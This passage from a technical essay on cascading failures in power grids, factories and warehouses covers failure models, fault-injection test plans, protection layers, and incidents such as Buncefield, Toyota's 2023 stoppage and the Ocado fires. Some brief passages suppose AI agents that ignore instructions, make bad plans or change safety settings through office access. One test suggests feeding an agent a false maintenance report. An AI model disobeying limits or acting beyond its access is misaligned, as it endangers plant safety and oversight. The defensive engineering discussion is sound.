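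Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found that in the same 14-year data, cascades with twice as many stages were about eight times rarer, or between four and five times rarer during storms. Cascades of ten or more stages made up 0.5 percent of the total, but 3.7 percent of those during storms. A single value of *r* for the whole year would therefore understate the danger during storms.

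Dobson calculated that an operator needs about 1,000 cascades to estimate the chance of a long one within a factor of 1.5. He said this utility would collect them in 1.3 years, but he seems to have divided by its outages per year instead of its cascades per year. The utility recorded 6,687 cascades in 14 years, so collecting 1,000 would take about two years. A hospital or factory may not record that many in its lifetime, so it cannot estimate *r* in this way. A branching model also predicts how many components will fail but not which ones, and past records are a poor guide to a grid that has since connected thousands of megawatts of data centres.

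### Following the load

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, proposed a model that does identify which components fail. Each node in a network, such as a power station, sends one unit to every other node along the shortest route. A node's load is the number of these routes that use it, and its capacity is

(1 + α) × its initial load,

where α, the tolerance parameter, is headroom as a share of normal load. At an α of 0.2, for example, each node can carry 20 percent more than it normally does. The modeller removes a node, finds the new shortest routes and removes every node whose load now exceeds its capacity. This repeats until no node is overloaded.

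For example, in a hypothetical ring of seven nodes, each node is at one end of six routes and in the middle of three others, so its load is 9. If one node fails, the other six form a line. All traffic between the line's two halves then has to pass through its two central nodes, which raises the load on each to 11. With an α of 0.2, each node's capacity is 10.8, so both central nodes fail and the other four are left in two separate pairs. With an α of 0.25, each node's capacity is 11.25 and no more nodes fail.

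In a larger network, the damage depends on how unequal the loads are. Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few hubs had far more links than the other nodes. When each node could carry 20% more than its normal load, removing the node with the highest load disabled or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when each node could carry twice its normal load, the largest connected group shrank by more than a fifth. Removing a random node usually did little damage. In networks where every node had three links, cascades didn't occur even when nodes could carry only 5% more than their normal load.

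Overloads can also appear far from the first failure. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the same rule to links instead of nodes and gives an example of a cascade that jumps across the network. In the utility records of real outages that Dobson and colleagues studied, only 17 percent of the steps in a cascade went to a neighbouring line, while 23 percent were the same line failing again. The other 60 percent went to lines further away, so an engineer who checked only the neighbours of a failed line would miss most of the spread. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles.

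This model needs only a list of nodes and links, so it is easy to apply even when real loads and ratings are secret. But it assumes that everything takes the shortest route and that capacity is always the same multiple of normal load.

### Two networks that need each other

Some failures spread because a component loses something it needs, even though nothing is overloaded. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied the two-network model introduced earlier, in which a node works only if its partner in the other network works and it is connected to the largest cluster in its own. Suppose network A is a power grid and network B is its communications network. Failures alternate between them as follows.

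1. Some nodes in A fail, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. The gaps cut other nodes in A off from its largest cluster. These stop working, and so do their partners.
3. B now has more gaps. Its links follow a different pattern, so different nodes are cut off from its largest cluster. They fail, along with their partners in A.
4. A has lost more nodes, so the process returns to the second step. It ends when no more nodes are cut off.

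The next table shows the results of the paper's equations for two very large random networks with an average of four links per node. The share of nodes still working is always the same in both networks, because when a node fails, its partner in the other network fails too.

| Stage | Percent still working if 35 percent fail at first | Percent still working if 40 percent fail at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
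| After the initial failures | 65 | 60 |
| After A loses the nodes that are cut off | 59 | 53 |
| After B does | 51 | 43 |
| After A does again | 48 | 39 |
| After B does again | 47 | 36 |
| After 10 such rounds | 46 | 27 |
| After 15 | 46 | 0 |

The first few rounds look similar in both columns, but one sequence stops and the other continues until nothing works. The two networks collapse when the share of nodes that survive the initial failures falls below 2.4554/*k*, where *k* is the average number of links per node. A single network of the same kind breaks up only below 1/*k*. With four links per node, the pair collapses after losing about 39 percent of its nodes, compared with 75 percent for one network alone.

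Two networks also collapse more abruptly than one. As damage to a single network increases, its largest cluster shrinks gradually towards nothing. With two networks, about 31 percent of the nodes still work at the threshold, and slightly more damage leaves none working.

In a single network, a few highly connected nodes, or hubs, help to hold the rest together after random failures. Hubs are less useful in a linked pair, because a hub in A may depend on a poorly connected node in B and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of connections per node, linked networks were therefore more vulnerable when those connections were spread more unevenly.

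### Objections from engineers

Models like these leave out voltages and currents. When a line fails, its electricity divides among all the remaining parallel paths according to their electrical properties, rather than moving only to the nearest lines. To test how much this matters, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, removed up to ten nodes from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid. They compared a measure based only on connections with the blackout predicted by a power-flow calculation in which overloaded lines trip.

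The connection measure was the share of generators that an average node could no longer reach. Its correlation with blackout size was only 0.477, where 1 is a perfect match, and for random failures it was 0.210. Many disturbances that cut the average node off from less than 10 percent of the generators still led to very large blackouts. The methods also gave different rankings of which substations most needed protection. Connection measures ranked nodes with many links or many shortest routes through them highest, while the power-flow model ranked nodes that carried the most power highest. Losing ten of these high-power nodes blacked out an average of 72 percent of the load.

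Hines and colleagues compared one model with another, not with real blackouts, so they did not prove the power-flow results correct. But the physical argument is strong, and an engineer who has power-flow data should use it. *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026) takes this approach. It simulates wind damage to lines, then trips every line that the redirected power overloads. The wind damage led to 8.6 further line outages on average, or about 5 percent of the lines that had survived the wind. When one particular line was among those damaged, the average was 23.4. The study uses relative limits instead of the utility's own ratings, so it is a better guide to which lines matter most than to how many would fail.

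The other objection is that links between networks can only spread failure in Buldyrev's model. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, also included the benefits of communication. They added a communication network to a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. A control centre used this network to measure overloads and quickly reduce supply or demand. They then disabled 5 percent of the nodes at random and varied the share of grid nodes connected to the communication network.

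| Version of the model | What links the failures | Effect of connecting more nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | Nothing, because communication nodes have reliable batteries | The grid survives more often |
| Non-ideal | A communication node may fail if its area loses power | The grid survives more often |
| Vulnerable | Generators and customers at a node disconnect as soon as its communications fail | The grid survives less often |
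| Connections only, as in Buldyrev's model | A failure in either network removes links in the other | The networks survive less often |

The result depends mainly on whether losing communications makes a working part of the grid shut down. Korkali and colleagues regard the vulnerable version as unrealistic because the industry designs its systems to avoid such shutdowns. But their other versions may be too favourable, since the control centre chooses the best possible action from the measurements it receives. The scenarios don't test wrong measurements or late commands. Paul Hines co-wrote both this paper and the comparison of the 40 grid areas, so the two criticisms are not fully independent.

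In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) found that an intermediate number of links between two networks could minimize the risk of a large cascade. In their model, a node that exceeds its capacity passes its load to its neighbours, some of which may be in the other network. When the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.05 to 7.5 percent, the chance of a cascade across more than half of one network fell by 70 percent. With more links, it rose again. The links let the second network absorb excess load, but they also let it send its own load back, and each added link increased the total load that could feed a cascade.

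The number of links between two networks that is best for one may not be best for the other, or for the two together. Brummitt and colleagues found that if the networks differ, only one of them can have its best number. Links that protect each network can also make the largest cascades across the whole system bigger. These findings come from a very abstract model, although the team also ran it on maps of two neighbouring power grids in the southeastern United States.

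These papers' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the links in their models do different things. A link supplies something a node needs to function in Buldyrev's model, carries information for control in Korkali's, and passes on excess load in Brummitt's. A real cable may do more than one of these. To judge whether adding a connection is dangerous, an engineer needs to know what it would carry and what would happen at each end if it failed.

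### Simulating the equipment and the messages together

A joint simulation can include both the benefits and harms of communications. It combines a physical simulator, which calculates temperatures, flows or voltages, with a network simulator, which tracks messages. A third program synchronizes their clocks.

1. The physical simulator advances to the moment when a sensor takes a reading.
2. The network simulator calculates when the reading will arrive, or drops it.
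3. The controller's program, which may be the real code, receives the reading and chooses a command.
4. The command goes back through the network simulator and changes the physical process when it arrives.

Running the two simulators together can reveal failures that neither would show alone. In the invented hospital, a heat model would show the server room overheating 12 minutes after the chillers stop. A network model might show that the restart command normally arrives after 8 minutes. But if the controller's computer slows down as it gets hot, the command might not arrive until minute 13. Only a simulation that adjusts the computer's speed for temperature would show that the servers fail before the command arrives.

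The engineer also has to choose a time step short enough to capture brief disturbances. The voltage dips in Virginia lasted no more than 66 milliseconds, so a simulator that advanced one second at a time could skip all of them and show every data centre staying connected. Shorter steps take more computing, so engineers often use them only for the part of the system where fast-acting equipment could trip.

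Even a detailed simulator should be checked against real events. Dobson and colleagues compared their utility's outages with those from OPA, a program that simulates overloads and line outages. OPA matched how often real cascades jumped long distances but produced too few short steps. The researchers suggested adding faults in protective relays and parallel lines. An earlier comparison found that OPA matched the sizes of real blackouts well, so a simulator can get blackout sizes roughly right while leaving out some of the ways a failure spreads.

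### Injecting faults on a test rig

The version of Korkali's model that describes a particular substation depends on what the substation's devices do when their communications fail. An engineer can find this out by fault injection, which means causing faults deliberately and recording the response. Simulation cannot establish what the devices will do, and their manuals may be wrong or incomplete.

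On a test rig, real controllers receive signals from a simulated process and send their commands back to it. The controllers behave as they would on site, but overheating in a simulated server room doesn't damage real servers. Engineers can therefore safely cut a controller's power, delay its messages, freeze a sensor reading or restart the device halfway through a task. Because the rig uses the same software and settings as the site, these tests can reveal a forgotten default that a simulation based on the design documents would leave out.

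The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. Running the two programs behind the AWS outage at normal speed might never reproduce the order of events that caused it. A tester could instead pause one program just after its check, let the other apply a newer plan, and then resume the first. The test would take minutes, but someone would first have to suspect that the check could go out of date.

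The number of combinations limits this method too. A hypothetical rig with 20 devices and five possible faults on each has 100 single faults, which would take about 17 hours to test at ten minutes each. Covering every pair of faults on different devices would require 4,750 tests, or 33 days of continuous testing. The engineer can use the dependency map and the simulations to choose the pairs most likely to matter, such as faults in two devices that share a supplier.

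### A test plan

For the invented hospital, a first set of tests might look like this.

| Test | Fault to inject | What counts as a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of one supplier | Cut each supply on the map in turn, for longer than the receiver's hold-up time | A system stops earlier than expected, or one stops that the map shows as unaffected |
| Simultaneous trips | Stop all the chillers that share a trip setting, including any on standby | Too few restart in time to cool the server room |
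| Delayed messages | Delay the restart command by 5, 10 and 15 minutes, then deliver an old stop command after a newer start command | The servers overheat at a delay the network could produce, or a chiller obeys the old command |
| Wrong data | Freeze the room's temperature reading at 20°C, then make it drift by 0.1°C a minute, then send a reading of 900°C | The controller reduces cooling while the room is overheating |
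| Combined faults | Repeat the tests of delays and wrong data with half the chillers off | Something fails that survived each fault separately |

Engineers should test a controller with several kinds of wrong data because it may reject one and accept another. A simple range check will catch a reading of 900°C but not a sensor stuck at 20°C, which looks normal. A check for sudden jumps will miss a slow drift. If an AI agent uses the readings, engineers should also give it a fluently written false report, such as a maintenance note about a test that never happened. The agent may respond differently each time, so they need to repeat these tests many times, mostly in simulation.

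The engineer should run the plan in a simulator first and then on a rig. On the live site, it is safer to inject only faults that had small effects in the earlier tests, with staff ready to take over. In each test, the engineer should record every failure that follows the injected fault and when it happened. If 40 single faults cause 10 further failures at the next stage, *r* for that step is 0.25. Because *r* tends to rise during a cascade, some tests should begin with equipment already out of service. The results apply to the faults the engineer chose, which may not resemble those that occur by chance.

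A test result holds only for the conditions tested. Four pumps that share a load pass the single-failure test at 70 percent of capacity and fail it at 80 percent, so a system that passes on a cool day could fail on a hot one. A later software update or new trip setting can also make the result out of date. A test confined to one site won't show what happens if a hundred neighbouring sites respond to the same fault.

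Long cascades are also so rare that even a large number of tests can miss them. At the rate in Dobson's records, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of 100 randomly chosen disturbances would produce a cascade of ten or more stages.

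## Building barriers that stop a failure from spreading

Once engineers know where a failure could spread, they need to put a barrier there. Some barriers limit what a controller can do or how fast it can act. Others store enough material to outlast a stoppage, or keep equipment far enough apart that damage in one place doesn't reach the next. Every barrier has a drawback, and many can break without anyone noticing because they aren't needed on an ordinary day. The best-documented cases come from factories, fuel depots and warehouses with conventional automation.

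### Hard limits and interlocks

A hard limit is a bound that something outside the controller enforces. For example, the controller of a factory's paint-drying oven might be able to choose any temperature up to 220°C, while a separate thermostat with its own sensor cuts off the gas at 240°C. If a bug, stale data or an AI agent's bad plan makes the controller overheat the oven, the thermostat still cuts off the gas. A limit inside the controller's program is weaker, because the fault that causes the overheating might also disable it. An instruction telling an AI agent to stay below 240°C is weaker still, because the agent may not follow it.

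An interlock blocks an action unless some condition is met. For example, an oven's gas valve might open only while the extraction fan is running, and opening the gate to a robot's work area might cut power to the robot's motors. *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, groups interlocks with trips and emergency shutdown as protection systems, and notes that these can be independent of ordinary process control or share parts with it, including the logic and utilities.

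Suppose the oven's thermostat breaks once every ten years on average, and staff discover this only when they test it. If they test it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the thermostat is out of action about 5 percent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 percent. But each test interrupts production, and a careless one can leave the thermostat disabled.

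An interlock can also start a cascade. If dust clogs the oven's airflow sensor, the interlock shuts the gas valve as if the fan had stopped, even though all the other equipment is working. As the oven cools, another interlock stops the conveyor so that wet parts don't leave the oven. The painting station behind it then has nowhere to put its parts, so it stops too.

A common remedy is to fit three sensors and act only when at least two agree. If each has a 1 percent chance of giving a false reading at a given moment, and the errors are independent, the chance that two or more do so is about 0.03 percent. The system can also still detect a real fan failure if one sensor misses it. However, three sensors in the same dusty duct may all clog in the same week, so the benefit is probably smaller.

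### Independent protection layers

An independent protection layer is a safeguard that works even if the controller and every other safeguard fail. Engineers estimate the combined effect of several layers by multiplication, a method called layer of protection analysis. Suppose a tank's controller lets the level rise dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop it one time in ten, and a separate safety system fails one time in a hundred. The expected number of accidents a year is

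0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000 years.

If the controller that causes the problem also produces the alarm, the two fail together, so the engineer has to leave the alarm out of the calculation. The estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents per year, or one in 1,000 years. If the safety system also relied on the controller's level sensor, a broken sensor could disable the controller, the alarm and the safety system at once.

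The probabilities usually come from published tables. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists suggested values for screening of 0.01 for a relief valve and 0.1 for a basic control system. According to the table's comments, the relief valve figure applies only if the valve is adequately designed, inspected and maintained.

#### Buncefield, December 2005

Alarms that share a part can fail together, as they did before the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account from the regulators of Britain's major-hazard sites, a tank was filling with petrol when its level gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. Its three alarms were set at different levels, but all used the gauge's reading, so none could sound. Control-room staff were used to relying on the alarms, and nobody stopped the flow.

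A separate switch near the top of the tank should have closed the valves automatically. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the company that installed it seems to have thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering, and left it off. So after periodic tests, the lever was either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it. Petrol began to spill at 5:37 a.m., and more than 250,000 litres escaped. At 6:01 a.m. someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

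A count of devices would have given the tank four safeguards against overfilling, but only one could protect it when the gauge stuck, and that one didn't work. The assumed rate of dangerous events would also have been wrong, because the gauge had been sticking intermittently since August. The spill barriers failed too. Fuel and firefighting chemicals leaked through the retaining wall around the tank, and the site's drains and catchment areas did not keep them out of the groundwater.

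#### How strict to be about independence

After Buncefield, operators of similar depots submitted calculations like the one above to the regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them. Many failed to show that the layers were independent, often because two layers seemed to share a level device or controller. The 0.1 probability of failure for an alarm or an operator's response usually came from a standard, with no evidence from the site. In 11 of the 15, both main layers were alarms that an operator had to answer, so one distracted person could cause both to fail.

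The estimates of how often an overfill might begin ranged from about 12 times a year to less than once in 4,000 years. The sites handled different fuels and deliveries, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a wide range.

Beedle (2020), a process-safety consultant, warns in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* that analysts can also be too strict about controllers that share equipment. In his example, a vessel's level controller and pressure controller run in the same control system, so a strict analyst would not count the pressure controller as protection when the level controller fails. Beedle argues that if the two use separate input and output cards, a fault that disabled only those two would be extremely unlikely, and a fault in the whole system would probably stop the plant and the flow into the vessel. On his figures, counting the pressure controller would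 cut the estimated accident rate, before any extra safety system, from 0.00012 to 0.00003 a year.

He also doubts the standard failure rate of 0.1 dangerous failures a year for each control loop. At that rate, a complex with 200 loops would have one every couple of weeks, which he considers more than plants generally experience. Overestimating the danger wastes money. In his cost-benefit example, an accident that would kill one person might justify spending about £80,000 on further protection if it is expected once in 10,000 years, but only about £4,000 if it is expected once in 100,000 years.

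Beedle's argument is convincing for a control system whose failures engineers have studied for years, but it depends on evidence about how the shared part fails. Many of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed included no such evidence. An AI agent that runs a process and also writes the operator's alarms should count as a single layer for now, because misreading the plant could affect both its control and its alarms, and nobody has a long record of how often that would happen.

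### What the safety and security standards cover

IEC (2022), the international body for electrical standards, defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". Its general standard, IEC 61508, sets out how to specify, build and check electronic safety systems, and has versions for machinery, process plants and nuclear power. The standard grades safety functions by how reliable they must be. For functions that are rarely needed, the lowest grade allows between one failure in 10 uses and one in 100, and each higher grade is ten times stricter. In the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, no overfill system was claimed to comply with IEC 61511, the version for process plants.

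IEC 61508 is in its second edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. A draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, divides software generally called AI into technology classes. The standard would apply to one class as it stands, and to another only with extra requirements from a separate document. A supplier would therefore need to establish a learned model's class before claiming that the model complies.

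The same draft leaves out the measures needed to keep intruders from interfering with a safety system. IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control, covers these. According to IEC (2020), the part on system design requires engineers to divide a system into zones and conduits, then assess the risk and set a target security level for each. Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* defines a zone as a group of systems with common security requirements and a conduit as a group of communication channels between zones.

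If the oven's thermostat is connected to a network, it needs protection from intruders as well as from faults. Even a very reliable thermostat won't prevent overheating if an intruder can raise its limit to 400°C. The factory could put its safety devices in their own zone, with a conduit that lets readings out but no commands in. Staff would then have to walk to the oven to change a setting, which is slower but stops an AI agent with an office login from changing it.

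### Rate limits

A hard limit keeps one quantity within bounds, but a controller can also do damage through many small actions that are each acceptable. An invented warehouse has 20 identical sorting machines, each running at 70 percent of capacity. A monitoring program takes a machine out of service if it seems to vibrate too much. If the program removes a fraction *f* of the machines and the work is shared equally, each of the others runs at

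0.7/(1 − *f*)

of its capacity. This is no more than 1 only if *f* is no more than 0.3. The program can therefore remove six machines, which leaves the other 14 at full capacity. A seventh removal would put the remaining 13 at 108 percent. In general, if identical units run at a fraction *u* of capacity, a controller can remove no more than 1 − *u* of them before the rest overload.

The cap has to count machines that are out of service for other reasons. If mechanics are already repairing two, the program can remove only four. The cap also has to fall as the load rises, since at 90 percent of capacity the warehouse can spare only two machines. Engineers should set the cap somewhat below the calculated limit, because at that limit the remaining machines would be running at full capacity and couldn't take on more work.

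AWS plans a similar cap for its load balancers, where automatic software removed healthy capacity during the October 2025 outage. It has not published the cap's size, but by the same arithmetic as for the sorting machines, it could be no more than 30 percent for equipment running at 70 percent of capacity.

According to AWS guidance, its load balancers can also "fail open". If health checks fail for too many of the servers in a zone, the load balancer sends traffic to all of them instead of removing more. This makes sense when the checks are more likely to be faulty than most of the servers are to have failed. It would be a bad rule for machines that could injure somebody, so a rate limit should apply to precautionary removals but not to protective trips. If the warehouse program reaches its cap on removals and still finds vibrating machines, it can call a technician and reduce the number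 of incoming parcels.

A cap on speed limits how quickly the program can remove machines, but not how many it can remove in total. If the program may remove one machine every ten minutes with no total cap, faulty vibration sensors on every machine would still cause it to empty the warehouse, but this would take more than three hours, which is long enough for staff to notice. The cap also delays removal when the vibration is real. If a bad batch of bearings damaged ten machines at once, the last would keep running for an hour and a half before the program could remove it.

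### Buffers and just-in-time supply

A buffer is a store of material between two steps that lets one continue while the other is stopped. If 60 parts are waiting between two stations and the second uses 2 a minute, the second can run for 30 minutes after the first stops. This period is the second station's hold-up time.

The first station needs protection too, because if the second stops, the first can continue only while there is somewhere to put its parts. If both normally handle 2 parts a minute, a rack with room for 120 parts, kept half full, lets either station run for 30 minutes while the other is stopped. The stock also takes time to rebuild. After the first station has been stopped for 20 minutes, only 20 parts are left, enough for another 10 minutes. If it can then make 2.5 parts a minute, it gains half a part a minute on the second station and needs 80 minutes to replace the missing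 40.

Buffers cost money, take up floor space and delay the discovery of mistakes. If the first station starts drilling holes in the wrong place, the second won't receive a bad part for half an hour, and by then the first will have made 60 of them.

Many manufacturers keep buffers small for these reasons. In August 2023 Toyota stopped 28 assembly lines at all 14 of its Japanese plants, according to TechRadar's *Toyota suffered a major outage after its servers ran out of storage*. Tom's Hardware's *Toyota Shut Down 14 Factories Due to 'Insufficient Disk Space'* cites a Reuters estimate that these plants make about a third of Toyota's cars. It also repeats a suggestion that the company's just-in-time system, in which plants hold only the parts they are about to use, made the problem worse.

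Toyota traced the stoppage to the servers that process orders for parts. During maintenance on 27 August, staff deleted and reorganised data in a database, the disk ran out of space, and the system stopped. The backup ran on the same system and failed in a similar way, so Toyota couldn't switch to it. Staff moved the data to a larger server on 29 August, and the plants restarted the next day. Toyota said a cyberattack was not the cause.

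A larger stock of parts could have kept the lines running, but only if it lasted more than a day. The invented station would need to hold 2,880 parts instead of 60 to cover 24 hours, and a car plant would need a similar stock of each of thousands of different components. Fixing the backup would almost certainly have been cheaper.

### Varied equipment and settings

Toyota had a backup, but it was too similar to the main system. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two servers is down 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 percent of the time. If a tenth of each server's downtime comes from a cause that affects both, they are down together about 0.11 percent of the time, or eleven times as often. Nearly all of that shared downtime comes from the common cause, so adding a third identical server would reduce it very little.

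Engineers have to vary whatever is likely to fail. If Toyota had bought its backup from another manufacturer but given it the same amount of disk space, the same data might have filled it too. More free space, or a rule against doing the same maintenance on both systems at once, would have been a better defence against this fault. For protective relays, the settings may be what needs to vary, as with the German inverters that now switch off at different frequencies.

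Using two different systems means that staff have to learn both, keep two sets of spare parts and install two sets of updates. The security team also has more software to check for flaws. It is therefore best to use different systems where a shared fault would do the most damage, such as for a controller and its backup.

### Fires in two robot warehouses

Separate zones keep a failure in one part of a site from reaching the rest. The online grocer Ocado stores goods in dense blocks called grids, and robots travel over the top to pick customers' orders. A fire in February 2019 destroyed its warehouse in Andover, in southern England. It started when an electrical fault in a charging unit ignited a robot's plastic lid, according to the Press Association's *Ocado shares drop after electrical fault revealed as cause of fire* (2019). The article does not list the robots' control software as a cause.

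Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) gives the order in which the barriers failed.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 1:41 a.m. | The fire started, and the automatic smoke detection did not notice it |
| 2:15 a.m. | An engineer saw the fire, and staff tried to put it out themselves |
| 2:26 a.m. | The sprinklers came on |
| Soon afterwards | Staff turned the sprinklers off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly |
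| About an hour after the fire started | Staff turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service |

The building's layout then made the fire very hard to fight. An ordinary warehouse has aisles for forklift trucks, which separate the racks and let people in. Andover's two grids were each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, and they weren't designed for people to enter. One was chilled and the other was not, but they shared a building, which the fire service could not save. Ocado Group acknowledged the next day, in a notice to investors titled *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019), that the fire "was not contained as we believed". The BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* puts the cost at £100 million and reports a plan to cut 400 jobs.

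The stored groceries were a buffer between suppliers and customers, but they also fuelled the fire. A larger buffer can make a different kind of failure worse, so engineers need to check what hazards the stored material could create.

Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority regards the sprinklers' five-minute interruption as a significant factor in their failure. Its later report, *Presentation* (2019), concludes that no firefighting could have prevented a total loss once the early delays had let the fire grow. It is harder to say whether uninterrupted sprinklers would have saved the building, because the fire had already burned for 45 minutes when they came on.

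Ocado removed the plastic lids from its robots, added smoke detectors close to the equipment and planned to install heat sensors. In July 2021 three robots collided and caused a fire at its warehouse in Erith, near London. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) reports that the fire damaged less than 1 percent of the grid. The sprinklers worked, and other warehouses took over some of the site's orders until it reopened two days later. Ocado credits this outcome to measures that limit the spread of fire, many of which it added after a safety review in 2019.

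This time the barriers held. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that about 100 firefighters attended and that the fire, which was very deep inside the building, was under control by 2:17 a.m., more than 13 hours after the first call. The outcome is encouraging for the new measures, but we can't separate their effect from that of working sprinklers, or from luck in where each fire started, by comparing only two fires. The claim that the measures contained this fire also comes from the company that sells the technology.

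### Zones that cannot help each other

A hypothetical warehouse with 20 sorting machines could divide them into four zones of five, each with its own conveyor, power supply and controller. This would keep a fault in one zone from spreading to the others, but a machine in one zone couldn't take over work from another.

| What goes wrong | One group of 20 | Four zones of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One machine stops | The others run at 74 percent of capacity | The others in its zone run at 88 percent |
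| Two machines stop at random | The others run at 78 percent | There is a 21 percent chance that both are in one zone, where the other three would need to run at 117 percent |
| A fault spreads to every connected machine | All 20 stop | Five stop |

Zones work well if spreading faults are the main danger, but poorly if machines mostly break down separately. A limited connection between zones can partly protect against both. When two machines fail in one zone, the other three fall short by half a machine's work. A conveyor that could carry just that much to a neighbouring zone would cover the shortfall and raise the neighbour's load only from 70 to 80 percent. Similarly, an intermediate number of links gave the lowest risk in Brummitt and colleagues' model.

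The zones also have to be separate for every kind of failure they are meant to contain. If four conveyors share a building, a jammed parcel stops only one of them, but a fire can spread to all four. A software fault can also affect all four if one program controls them.

### Islanding

Islanding uses the same idea but splits the system only when there is trouble. Suppose a factory uses 10 megawatts, has three 2-megawatt generators, and normally also draws power from the public grid. If the grid's voltage or frequency goes far outside its limits, a relay disconnects the factory, which then runs on its own generators.

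The generators can supply only 6 megawatts, so the factory has to drop at least 4 megawatts of demand almost immediately. If it doesn't, the generators slow down and trip, and the factory loses all power. Managers need to decide in advance which equipment to cut off, because nobody will have time to discuss it. They might keep the fire pumps, ventilation and furnace cooling running, and stop packaging and paint drying.

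The factory uses 10 megawatts and the three generators can supply 6, so dropping 4 megawatts of load leaves no headroom. To survive the loss of one generator, the factory has to drop 6 megawatts and run on the remaining 4. Managers could drop 4 at first and the other 2 only if a generator fails, but the second cut would depend on another relay working in time.

Islanding can also harm the grid that the factory disconnects from. When the Virginia data centres disconnected suddenly, the grid's voltage rose. If the factory is exporting power when it islands, the grid loses supply instead, perhaps when power is already short. The relay's settings therefore need the same check as any other trip setting, including how many neighbouring sites would disconnect at the same moment.

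## Choosing what a device does when it loses contact or needs help

A factory that disconnects from the grid usually has staff on site who can take over, but a drug pump or driverless car may be unattended when it stops receiving messages from its supervisor or meets a situation its program cannot resolve. Engineers therefore choose in advance a safe state, which the device enters when it cannot continue normally.

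A device that loses contact or needs help can stop, hold its last setting, continue under local rules or hand over to a person. Stopping works well when the device's own action is the main danger. Holding the last setting suits a process that changes slowly, but the setting becomes less suitable over time. Local rules need sensors and a program that work without the network. Handing over works only if someone is available, understands the problem and can act in time.

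| Device | Reasonable choice | Why | If many do it at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Painkiller pump | Stop and sound an alarm | An overdose is more dangerous than pain | Nurses face a whole ward of patients in pain |
| Ventilator | Keep the last safe settings and sound an alarm | The patient may not be able to breathe without it | Patients keep breathing, but staff have to work out whom to check first |
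| Lift | Go to the nearest floor, open the doors and stop | A stop between floors traps people | People who cannot use the stairs are stuck on their floor |
| Factory robot | Stop moving but keep its grip | Cutting all power could drop a heavy part | Production stops |
| Vehicle | Leave the traffic lane, then stop | A car standing in a lane blocks others | Kerb space runs out and the road fills with stationary cars |

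Some of these combine two choices. The lift, for example, follows a local rule first and then stops, which requires a battery large enough for one short trip. Without that battery, somebody has to get the passengers out. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists rescuing people from lifts among the extra work that power cuts bring the city's firefighters.

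### A painkiller pump whose permission expires

After an operation, patients can often give themselves an opioid painkiller by pressing a button on a pump. Too much of the drug can stop their breathing, so the pump limits the number of doses. *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, Ayoub and colleagues, 2016) explains how overdoses still happen. A nurse may program the wrong limit, someone may load the wrong concentration, or a visitor may press the button.

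Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Massachusetts General Hospital, among them David Arney, Miroslav Pajic, Insup Lee and Julian Goldman, designed a system to catch such overdoses. A pulse oximeter clipped to the patient's finger measures heart rate and blood oxygen and sends the readings to a supervisor, a program that can stop the pump over the network. *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems* (Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues, 2012) studied whether the system would stop the pump soon enough.

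*Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS* (Mangharam and Pappas, 2012) divides the patient's condition into safe, alarming and critical regions. Once the patient enters the alarming region, the pump has to stop before the patient reaches the critical one. The worst-case delays total 3.8 seconds: 1 second for the sensor, 0.5 for the network, 0.2 for the supervisor, 0.1 for the pump to process the command and 2 for it to stop.

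This total must not exceed the shortest time in which a patient could pass through the alarming region. In the team's simplest patient model, blood oxygen falls exponentially towards a minimum level *C*. If the alarming region begins at *H*₁ and the critical region at *H*₂, the time between them is

(1/α) × ln((*H*₁ − *C*)/(*H*₂ − *C*)),

where α sets how fast the level falls. In an invented case, the level falls towards 70 percent, the regions begin at 90 and 85 percent, and α is 0.01 per second. The patient then takes 28.8 seconds to cross the alarming region, which leaves plenty of time for a stop command to arrive.

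But the network might lose the stop command, and the pump would keep running. Mangharam and Pappas propose that the supervisor instead send permission to run for a limited period. Each new message renews the permission. If the messages stop, the permission expires and the pump stops.

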